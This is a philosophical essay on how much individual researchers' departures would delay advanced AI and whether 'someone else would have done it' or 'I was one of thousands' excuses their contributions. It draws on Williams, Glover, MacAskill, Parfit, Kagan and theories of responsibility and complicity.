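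Suppose a tree has 100 apples and AI agents can reach only the lowest 60. Humans working alone pick half of what is left each year, so they would need 2.3 years to get down to 20 apples. If agents quickly clear the lowest 60, humans need only one year to go from 40 to 20. The agents save 1.3 years, but humans still pick half of what is left each year. If all the humans leave, 40 apples stay on the tree however many agents the lab runs.

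If departures remove a tenth of the human labour, the last stretch takes 11% longer, which adds about 40 days. Without agents, the same loss would have added 94 days. In this model, agents reduce the delay by shortening the time remaining, not by making the remaining work less dependent on people.

Cunningham and Shetty collected evidence that agents' discoveries were shallow in early 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, and several companies have since used it in much larger models. Two improvements from AI each cut the time by about 1%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also let an agent work on a small model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training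 about 11% more efficient. Karpathy had missed all of them but didn't consider any groundbreaking.

Cunningham and Shetty guessed that agents could then improve an already optimised algorithm by as much as a professional would in somewhere between a week and a month. Running a second agent didn't add another month's worth of progress, because it tended to find the same improvements. But each new generation of AI models can find harder improvements, and if generations arrive every few months, the jumps can look like steady acceleration. That may be why METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic in October. The evidence from spring may also be out of date. METR's result counts against the version of the model in which agents soon run out of improvements they can find and wait for humans, but it doesn't show how much improvement is possible in total.

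### Fading or growing leverage

These trends may mean that individual researchers are losing their leverage. Agents took over coding first, and they are now getting better at the judgment thought to set top researchers apart. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time the following April. The difficult points may be the ones where the human was most likely to go wrong, so the 64% figure probably overstates Claude's judgment a little. Even so, losing a researcher with very good judgment does less harm to a lab that can run thousands of copies of a model with decent judgment.

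In its essay on superstar pay, Epoch AI argues that as research turns into managing "an army of Claudes", people with deep research intuition and years of experience as managers will become more productive and earn even more, at least for a while. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. In about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more expertise a person brought, the more work Claude did per instruction. But the sessions came from all kinds of users, and few can have involved frontier AI research.

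Directing more agents doesn't necessarily make a researcher harder to replace. A researcher might direct agents that do 2% of the field's research, more than three times the star's 0.6%. The agents stay when she leaves, so if her successor directs them 90% as well, the field loses a tenth of 2%, or 0.2%. When the star left, the field lost 30% of 0.6%, or 0.18%. Her departure has almost the same effect as the star's, even though she has a much larger part in the research and her lab may pay her accordingly. Epoch AI could therefore be right about pay even if it is wrong about timelines or says nothing about them.

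A stronger argument for growing leverage is that the pace of research depends more on human judgment when AI speeds up everything else. If a project needs one hour of direction for every nine hours of execution, and agents make execution ten times as fast, ten hours of work become 1.9, and direction takes up 53% of the time instead of 10%. If the person giving direction then works 20% more slowly, the project takes 13% longer, compared with 2.5% longer before agents. Google's figure of 88% is consistent with this, since it implies that people are still involved in most of the work even though AI writes most of the code.

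But the argument holds only as long as people remain better at directing the work. Once agents can do that hour of work too, the human share drops from 53% to nothing. Researchers' leverage could therefore grow for some time and then disappear quickly, in which case both views would be right, but about different years. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on only a few months of data from one company.

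If Todd is right, the formula should count only the time until people's research stops mattering. The delay caused by departures would last beyond that point but stop growing. For the 100 researchers leaving in December 2026, the period is about 13 months instead of five years, which cuts the delay from three months to about 20 days if the other assumptions stay the same. Even if scarce judgment raised labour's share of progress from half to all of it, the delay would be about 40 days.

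## Does "someone else would have done it" excuse a researcher?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

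This is the replacement excuse, the defence that an act is not wrong, or is less wrong, because someone else would have done it. It concerns substitution, where one person does what another would otherwise do. (A researcher who pleads that she was only one of thousands who built a system together is making a different defence.)

Researchers need the excuse that someone else would have done the work only if they think the work does harm. But if being replaceable reduces blame for bad outcomes, it should also reduce credit for good ones, so a researcher who expects AI to cure diseases can't take full credit for the lives her work saves.

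The earlier estimate assumed that others would make up for 70% of a departing researcher's work, which reduced the delay caused by the star's exit to 1.6 days. For an average researcher, who does a thirtieth as much, the same assumption would reduce the delay from a little over four hours to about 80 minutes. In both cases, the excuse would cover 70% of the researcher's work. But philosophers disagree about whether other people's willingness to do something affects the morality of doing it, so the excuse may not cover even that much.

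### Two weapons scientists

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably push the work along with more zeal.

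Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so they would say George should take the job. It would end his family's troubles and slow the development of the weapons. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and it also bothered him that a utilitarian would find it obvious.

Williams traced the answer to what he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George can then disclaim responsibility for the research that would have happened without him, but if he refuses the job, he is responsible for his rival's extra zeal. A utilitarian who accepts the replacement excuse must therefore accept that refusing can be wrong.

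In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed a similar scientist, who develops chemical weapons but admits that it would be better if his country didn't. The scientist says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise do the work. Glover thought this argument was hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences. But if it is a good defence of weapons research, it seems to be a good defence of almost anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer.

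### How good the replacement is

The excuse assumes that the replacement would have done the same thing equally well. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who might have saved nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. Harm can be counted the same way. If Sophie did ten units of damage in some other job and her replacement would have done nine, she would still be responsible for one unit.

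The difference a researcher still makes can be serious when the stakes are high. Even the star's 1.6 days would matter a great deal if each day meant thousands more or fewer deaths.

The excuse works unusually well for George because he is both more scrupulous and slower than his rival. A careful AI researcher may well be faster than the person who would take her place. If so, a lab that hires her will work more carefully but also reach advanced AI sooner. If she thinks an earlier date is dangerous, she has to decide whether the extra care outweighs that danger. The fact that someone careless would otherwise have the job isn't enough to justify taking it.

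The excuse also leaves out when somebody else would have done it. Hinton was probably right if he meant that somebody would eventually have made neural networks work. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the standard method of training them, which he helped to popularise in the 1980s. But he kept working on neural networks through long periods when most AI researchers had given up on them, and without the few people who persisted, it might have taken a long time. That delay would not matter if bad actors would misuse AI just as badly whenever it arrived, but ten years could make a great difference if the danger is that AI arrives before people have prepared for it.

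The excuse that someone else would have done it is weakest for the researchers who are hardest to replace. One commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a LessWrong discussion, called Hinton one of the few people who "definitely" can't use it. The commenter had a point about people like Hinton, but "definitely" is too confident given how many others worked on the same methods.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, had once encouraged people to think about replaceability when choosing a job. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) qualified that advice. The charity argued that someone who fits a job well is probably not very replaceable, and that arguing otherwise requires a detailed analysis of the profession, like the one it had made for doctors. It also suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't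 hire you.

A lab asked how much difference a candidate would make might flatter her, and its answer would probably describe her effect on the lab rather than on the field. Still, a researcher who negotiated her salary by claiming that nobody else could do her job would have trouble arguing later that someone else would have done the same work.

### Where the displaced candidate goes

So far the comparison has been between two people and one job. But the candidate who doesn't get the job will usually do something else, and this can change the result a good deal.

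Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann is outside AI and considering a job at a frontier lab, where she would move the field forward by ten days over her career. If she refuses, the lab will hire Ben, who would move it forward by nine. Todd (2012) calls this comparison the Simple Analysis in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. By that analysis, Ann speeds up the field by one day.

If Ann takes the job, however, Ben may go to a rival lab and take the place of Carla, who would have contributed eight days there and now goes into finance. The field then has Ann's ten days and Ben's nine instead of Ben's nine and Carla's eight, a gain of two days. Todd calls this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect. However long the chain is, the contributions of the people in the middle cancel out, as long as each is equally productive in either job. The field gains Ann's contribution and loses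 that of whoever ends up outside it. If that person would have contributed only one day, Ann speeds up the field by nine days, nearly all of her ten.

The excuse is therefore much stronger when the field has a fixed number of jobs and plenty of people who could do them almost as well. If labs hire everyone who is good enough, Ann's arrival pushes nobody out, and the field could gain all ten days. It might gain less if her experiments take compute away from her colleagues.

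The chain also weakens the older chemist's case. If George takes the job, his rival will look for work as a chemist elsewhere. The rival may take his zeal to another weapons laboratory, and George will then have slowed the research at one laboratory and sped it up at another. If the rival ends up making fertiliser instead, the argument is as good as the older chemist thinks.

The person who refuses will also do something else. Glover pointed out that the other candidates for a weapons job probably don't choose their work by its benefit to society. A scientist who does can refuse the job and look for a more useful project, while her replacement might not have done anything especially useful otherwise. To know what difference Ann makes overall, we would have to compare what everyone in the chain does in each case, including outside AI.

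### If every candidate says it

Suppose ten qualified scientists could fill a weapons job. Each can truthfully say that one of the other nine would take it. If this excuses whoever takes the job, then none of the ten has done anything wrong, even though together they could have left it empty. Each scientist's excuse is true only because the other nine are willing to take the job too.

People often respond to this reasoning by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thought this question was less helpful than it looks. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but the excuse depends on the fact that someone else would otherwise do the work. The more accurate question is what would happen if scientists took such jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. It would make no difference,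 which is the claim the excuse relies on.

One could avoid this by ignoring how other people behave, but that can lead to disaster. A country might reason that the world would be safer if every country disarmed, disarm alone, and be destroyed by a neighbour that hadn't. Glover concluded that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, should do without the test until somebody finds a better version.

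Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. One who takes the job intending to do it slowly has to deceive an employer for years. The habit of deceit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life, and the self-disgust may be hard to bear. So for a consequentialist, the excuse can fail even when the replacement would do the same work.

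But side effects can also favour taking the job. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist's refusal might influence hardly anyone, and that accepting might have the better consequences if the scientist also had a large family and no other prospects. He contrasted such people with Bertrand Russell, whose public dissent could matter a great deal. Famous AI researchers are more like Russell. Even if a lab could replace one of them within a week, nobody else's refusal would have the same effect on opinion.

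Some side effects feed on themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell it too. Refusals might spread in the same way. Suppose one of the ten scientists refuses, and each of the other nine independently has a 50% chance of accepting. The chance that all nine refuse is 1 in 512, so the first scientist is almost certainly right that someone else will do it. If opinion shifts until each has only a 10% chance of accepting, the chance that all nine refuse rises to 39%. The prediction that someone else will do it can therefore go from safe to doubtful in ten years, and scientists who repeat it help to keep it true.

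### The rival killer

Hardly anyone would excuse a hired killer because a rival would have taken the contract, even if the victim would certainly have died on the same day. On duty-based views, this is because each of us has a duty not to murder, and another person's willingness to commit the murder doesn't release us from it. When two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the first boy broke the window, even if the second stone would have broken it a moment later.

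It is harder to say which other jobs come under such a duty. Glover objected that a list of absolute prohibitions would have to be enormous to defeat every use of the excuse, and that nobody has a principle for deciding what belongs on it. A short list of general rules, such as a ban on killing the innocent, avoids that problem but gives little guidance on work whose harm is indirect or uncertain, which includes most AI research.

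MacAskill distinguishes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing, from "morally controversial" ones, such as working for an arms company or a petrochemical firm. He argues that taking a well-paid but controversial job and giving away much of the money can be better than taking an innocent job that pays less. He is ranking careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, so he doesn't claim that anyone has to take the controversial job.

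Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer. If she had refused the job, someone else would have taken it and caused at least as much pollution. Carbon dioxide harms the same people whoever emits it, so nobody is worse off because Sophie has the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that if the world's worst-off people understood the situation, they would all ask her to take the job.

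In this argument, Sophie's replaceability only removes an objection to the job, and her donations are the main reason to take it. The argument does little to excuse a researcher who thinks her work on AI is harmful and spends her whole salary on herself.

If faster AI is harmful, a researcher who is better than her replacement leaves people worse off by taking the job, because AI arrives sooner than it would have without her. MacAskill has a separate argument for people who do more harm than their replacements would. He compares them to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, foreseeing but not intending that some civilians will die. The bombing can be justified if the benefit is much larger than the harm, but not if it kills 100 civilians to save 101. A researcher who is hard to replace would therefore have to do enough good to clearly outweigh the extra harm, while one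 who does no more harm than her replacement would need to do only some extra good.

MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Few researchers at a frontier lab could say they do the same, since labs hire them to work faster than rival labs.

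A post on the practical ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises the objection that donations may not be enough. It quotes a commentator, Allen, who worked on Wall Street for over thirty years and reckons that everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the damage they caused. MacAskill could reply that a replaceable trader needs to make up only for the damage that her replacement would not have done. That may be right for one trader, but if everyone in the industry gave the same reply, nobody would have to make up for most of the damage.

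MacAskill excludes contract killing partly because a decent person could hardly bring herself to do it and a murderer who gave to charity would disgrace philanthropy. But the argument about Sophie needs a better reason than these practical ones. It would otherwise seem to allow a killer who donates his fee and kills less painfully than his rival, since nobody would be worse off than if the rival had taken the contract.

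The obvious difference is that the killer intends a death and the engineer doesn't. But even intentional killing may sometimes be right. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots the other one himself. The captives are begging Jim to accept, and Williams thought he probably should. The hired killer saves nobody, and his victim hasn't asked him to do it.

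Researchers at frontier labs don't aim at anyone's death, so one can reject the killer's excuse without rejecting theirs. On a duty-based view, much depends on whether building advanced AI wrongs the people it puts at risk. If it does, the fact that someone else would have done the work doesn't excuse the researcher by itself, but if it doesn't, the researcher may not need an excuse.

### Keeping one's hands clean

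Williams's own objection to George's taking the job was about integrity. People build their lives around commitments to causes, institutions and other people, and George's opposition to chemical weapons may be such a commitment. A utilitarian asks him to abandon it because his rival is keen on weapons, so the overall outcome would be better if George took the job. Williams called this demand absurd because it would cut George off from his own convictions and make him a mere instrument for producing the best overall outcome, whatever other people happened to want.

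On this view, George and his rival are each specially responsible for their own actions, so George would still have a reason to refuse even if his rival would replace him perfectly.

The usual reply is that George is being squeamish, and that other people will suffer so that he can keep his conscience clear. Williams answered that this treats George's reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling. To George, the reluctance expresses a belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

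Glover was not convinced. People can examine their moral feelings and set some of them aside without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may think about what medicine gains from them and decide the reaction was excessive. An atheist who still feels guilty about missing church has good reason to ignore the guilt, though it may feel exactly like any other moral feeling.

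Glover also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's declaration that lies may come into the world, even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way, but he thought we easily slide from admiring a person to endorsing all their decisions. Honesty and a horror of killing are excellent traits that can sometimes lead to the wrong choice. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a good trait that was too strong, but he would think Jim selfish for refusing in order to protect his integrity when shooting would have saved nineteen lives.

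Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, so he didn't claim that integrity always comes first. He also asked how much it matters that the people at risk in Jim's case are real and standing in front of him, when in other cases they may be hypothetical, distant or not yet born. A worried AI researcher is usually closer to George's position than to Jim's. A utilitarian would answer that future people matter just as much and are only harder to picture.

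MacAskill accepts, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, but argues that the point doesn't apply to everyone choosing a career. Many people have no deep commitment against the industry they are considering, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, an environmentalist may hate petrochemical companies because they damage the climate, yet be able to protect it better by working for one and giving her salary away. Friedrich Engels, who detested capitalism, worked for years at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

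The case of Engels doesn't apply easily to a researcher who thinks frontier AI itself is the danger. Engels's firm was a tiny part of the capitalism he opposed, and his work there paid for the campaign against it. A researcher who speeds up what she fears needs some benefit that outweighs the added danger, and the fact that someone else wanted the job isn't one. But a researcher who sincerely thinks AI will do great good has no such conflict, so integrity gives her no reason to refuse.

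### When people use the excuse

Economists have tested whether the excuse changes what people do. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) reports experiments in which participants could take a selfish action or forgo it. In some situations, another participant could take it if they didn't. If the excuse influences people, they should take the selfish action more often in those situations.

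In the first version of Bartling and Özdemir's study, participants used the excuse that someone else would have done it only when no social norm classed the action as immoral. In the version later published in a journal, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) report a series of experiments and say more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's influence. The role of norms is therefore plausible but less certain than it first appeared.

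*If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference paper on shopping and social responsibility, summarises earlier experiments as showing that people's use of this excuse depends strongly on norms and on whether they think their own choice will change the outcome. It also cites a 2022 study in which the excuse accounted for a complete collapse of moral standards in markets where participants could trade many units.

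Replacement doesn't explain every such collapse. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that about 46% of people would let a mouse die for €10 when they decided alone, compared with about 76% in a market with several buyers and sellers. But the people deciding alone had chosen only once, while the traders had repeated opportunities. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect, then found that the difference disappeared when both groups had repeated opportunities, so repetition rather than the market had eroded people's morals.

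Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse more directly in a survey experiment on consumption. Participants chose between making money for themselves and avoiding carbon emissions, and different groups had different excuses available. One excuse was that other people would consume whatever the participant gave up, and another was that the product would otherwise go to waste. Both excuses made people choose more selfishly, and the waste excuse had the larger effect, according to Holzmann (2026). People who had an excuse also thought selfish choices were more common and more socially acceptable.

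That last result is a problem for anyone who relies on the excuse. "Someone else would have done it" is a claim about how other people behave, and people seem more willing to believe it when they can use it as an excuse. A researcher who wants a job at a frontier lab may therefore overestimate how many others would do the same work in her place.

These experiments involve small stakes and ordinary participants rather than AI researchers, so they can't show how often researchers reason this way. But frontier AI research looks like the sort of work where the excuse has the most influence, because people disagree about whether the research is wrong and there is no settled norm against it. If a norm did develop against some kind of AI work, researchers would probably use the excuse less. The excuse would also be true less often, because fewer people would be willing to do the work.

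## How is responsibility divided among thousands of contributors?

The 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000, not counting the people who made the chips or wrote the text the models learned from. If such a model does great harm or good, each contributor can say that her part was tiny. Unlike the excuse that someone else would have done the same work, this defence is available even if all 3,000 people are hard to replace.

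### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by two criteria: whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Someone who says "it would have happened anyway" is denying that their act mattered, while someone who says "nobody told me" or "I had no choice" is denying knowledge or freedom. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the group as a whole. At a frontier lab, the person at the top would be the chief executive, who may never have heard of the decision about training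 data that caused the trouble. Blaming the whole group treats the employee who argued against a release the same as the one who pushed it through.

Some philosophers argue that an organisation can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick". They distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose a model helps someone make a poison. One team taught it chemistry, another built a filter that failed, and an executive released it despite a warning about the filter. No one person is responsible for the whole disaster, but at least some of these people are responsible for parts of it.

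### Dividing the outcome by the number of people

The simplest way to share responsibility is to divide the outcome equally among the contributors. If 3,000 people built a model that saved 3 million lives, each would be credited with saving 1,000. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view and listed it first among five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

Derek Parfit tested the share-of-the-total view on an imagined rescue. A hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and the weight of four people on a platform would lift them out. Four people are already going. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share is a fifth of a hundred, or twenty lives, so on the share-of-the-total view you should join. But the four can save the miners without you, and if you join them, the ten people elsewhere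 will die.

In another version, the rescue fails unless all four people who can help, including you, take part. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. On this view, your share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so you should leave to save the fifty, even though a hundred miners will then die.

Parfit in effect proposed looking at your counterfactual impact instead. In the first case joining saves nobody, and in the second it saves a hundred people. The same is true for all four rescuers in the second case, so each of them saves a hundred lives, with the others' help. The four totals add up to 400, although there were only a hundred miners. Parfit saw no problem with this because he wasn't dividing a fixed amount.

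The number of names on a paper is a poor guide to anyone's responsibility. If a project needed only four researchers, a fifth may have added nothing to the outcome. If it needed everyone on the team, it would have failed had any one of them been missing, whether the team had four members or forty.

The second mistake Parfit identifies is to look only at the effects of single acts. In his example, two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Neither man made a difference, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither man would have done anything wrong. Parfit thought this was absurd and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act itself harms no one.

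Holding a group responsible requires some way of telling who belongs to it. Parfit proposed the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", the group responsible for a killing by two gunmen could include Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently. But there can be more than one smallest group. If a rescue needs four people on a platform and five stand on it, the rescue fails if any two step off, so there are ten such pairs. A lab with plenty of spare talent might have millions of these groups, with every researcher in many of them.

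The other three mistakes are to ignore very small chances, very small effects, and effects too small for anyone to notice. A nuclear engineer shouldn't disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Parfit's best-known example is about the last of these mistakes. Each of a thousand torturers used to put a different victim in severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before.

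The pace of AI may work in the same way. On the earlier assumptions, an average researcher who left the field would delay advanced AI by about 80 minutes, which nobody could detect. But bringing advanced AI forward by 80 minutes would save more than 500 people if it prevented 10,000 deaths a day, and kill more than 500 if it caused that many. When contributions add up, "I was one of thousands" is a weak defence, because the number of people affected can be much larger than the number of contributors.

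Parfit later changed his mind about the second mistake. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he decided that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think his shot would kill, and that is enough to blame him. Parfit found the case harder if each was certain the other would shoot, and said blame might then depend on why they shot. A researcher who joins a lab because she is certain others will build the same system anyway is closer to this second pair of gunmen, so her reasons for joining matter too.

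According to the draft, blame is also not a fixed quantity to be divided among contributors. Two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve only half the blame. If that is right, doubling a lab's staff doesn't halve anyone's blame.

### Thresholds

An outcome doesn't always change a little with each contribution. A lab either starts a training run or doesn't, and most single contributions won't decide which. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argued that individual acts in such situations still matter, because each has a small chance of making a large difference.

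His main example is buying a chicken, which seems to have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. Suppose the shop orders 25 more chickens after every 25th sale. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken to the shop's orders on average. The blog post *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) generalizes this as 1/N × N, because a larger batch makes a customer less likely to trigger an order but makes the order larger by the same factor.

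Here is a version for AI, with invented numbers. A lab has booked a supercomputer and will start training if its researchers have 20 improvements ready. Otherwise it must wait 40 days for the next booking. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that a researcher's colleagues will have exactly 19 ready, contributing one of her own brings the run forward by two days on average, even though it will probably not change the start date.

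The weak point is the assumed 1 in 20 chance. If her colleagues usually have about 30 improvements ready, the chance that they will have exactly 19 might be 1 in 1,000, and her expected effect falls to about an hour. Budolfson (2018) makes this kind of objection to Kagan, Parfit and others in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Real supply chains contain waste and slack that can absorb one customer's choice, so the chance of triggering an order may be much lower than 1 in N. Labs also have slack, such as spare staff and abandoned projects. Kagan's argument still shows that a researcher can't assume her effect is zero, but she can't assume it equals the average either.

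Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year with two objections. Even where a threshold exists, the expected harm may not outweigh what the person gains by acting, and some harms may have no threshold. Kagan argued that as the torturers press their buttons, there must be a press at which a victim would first report more pain. Nefsky didn't think this proved that any single press makes the pain worse. Similarly, a man can go bald one hair at a time without the loss of any particular hair making him bald.

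If cautious people leave a lab one by one, its culture may go from careful to reckless, though nobody could name the departure that did it. Nefsky argued that people can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as it might still fail to happen for lack of such help. By that standard, a researcher helps a project by joining while it might still run short of people, even if it turns out to have had enough without them, but not by joining once it has everything it needs.

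### Tests that don't need a pivotal person

Lawyers have long had to deal with harms that several people caused at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a test from legal theory called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, a person's act was a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it.

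Both gunmen pass the test. Each man's shot belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to kill without the other man's shot, and that set would not have been enough without his own. The test also works for an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Any six votes make a majority and five don't, so every voter is a necessary element of some set of six, and all eleven caused the victory.

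The NESS test captures causal responsibility in its weaker sense, contributing to an outcome without necessarily changing it. It therefore covers the engineer who keeps the chips running as well as the researcher who writes the training code. Porter and colleagues use it as a threshold, so a person needs only to be a cause, not the main one. This answers anyone who says "I caused nothing", but it puts the chief scientist and the electrician in the same category.

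Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure degrees. A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one voter could decide the result. So k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. These numbers aren't shares of a total: they add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide.

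If a researcher does a job that a model can't do without, and nobody else could have done it, her degree of responsibility for the model is 1. If one colleague could have replaced her, the model would have depended on her only if that colleague had been unavailable, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2. With three able substitutes, it is 1/4. The replacement excuse, in its simplest form, would reduce her responsibility to zero if she had even one perfect substitute.

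But these fractions depend on how we describe the case. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case like that of the two boys and the window, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because the bottle would then have survived without her throw. If we reject that scenario as unrealistic, because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2. The researcher's substitutes are like Billy. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on who actually did the work will assign the researcher a degree of 1 however many substitutes she had, so the formula can't settle the dispute about the replacement excuse.

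Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A researcher who thinks it equally likely that she has no substitutes or three would have a degree of blame of 5/8, halfway between 1 and 1/4. (What researchers can foresee about the outcome itself is a separate matter.)

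Members of a group can also differ in power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same approach, describes an election that one voter can decide because he controls a block of eight votes. His degree of responsibility is 1. A second voter's is 1/2, because his vote would matter if the first voter split the block four and four. A chief scientist who controls most of a lab's compute resembles the voter with the block.

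The formula awkwardly implies that a company could reduce everyone's responsibility to almost nothing by hiring more substitutes. If the vote is 1,001 to 0, for example, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might be a better name, since their measure leaves out people's intentions and alternatives. They also point out that responsibility often isn't diluted like this under American law. If Suzy and Billy together break a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

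### Complicity

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong through knowingly taking part in it, even without being its main perpetrator. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argued that people can be complicit even if their participation made no difference to the outcome. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand British and American aircraft took part. The firestorm would have been much the same without any one crew. Kutz held that each airman was still accountable for what they all did together, because each intentionally took part in it.

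Kutz ties responsibility to the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. An airman who hates a raid can still have that intention, and so can a researcher who dislikes her lab's strategy but trains its models anyway. A worker at a power station that supplies a whole region, including a data centre, probably doesn't have it.

The legal philosopher John Gardner objected that this view separates complicity too much from causation, since an accomplice has to contribute something to the wrong. Even if everyone who knowingly takes part is accountable for the whole, we still need a way to say that some are much more to blame than others.

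Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin tried to provide one in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In outline, their formula for blame is

(responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here means how freely the person acted, and how far they knew that they were contributing and that the result was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution includes how essential the person's help was, how closely it led to the wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the person helped make the plan. Shared purpose is how far the person wanted what the main wrongdoers wanted. Because responsibility multiplies everything else, a person who acted in innocent ignorance gets no blame, however much they contributed. But someone who shares the wrongdoers' purpose gets some blame even for a trivial contribution.

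Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a lab wrongly rushes out a dangerous model. Four of its employees might compare like this:

| Employee | Part in the plan | Contribution to the model | Shares the aim of rushing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Helps decide what to build and when | Directs the work of hundreds | Yes |
| Pretraining researcher | Carries out part of it | Makes the model more capable; has a few substitutes | Perhaps, if she wants to beat rivals |
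| Safety researcher | Advises on release | Reduces some dangers, but may make release easier | No |
| Data centre engineer | None | Keeps the chips running; has many substitutes | Probably indifferent |

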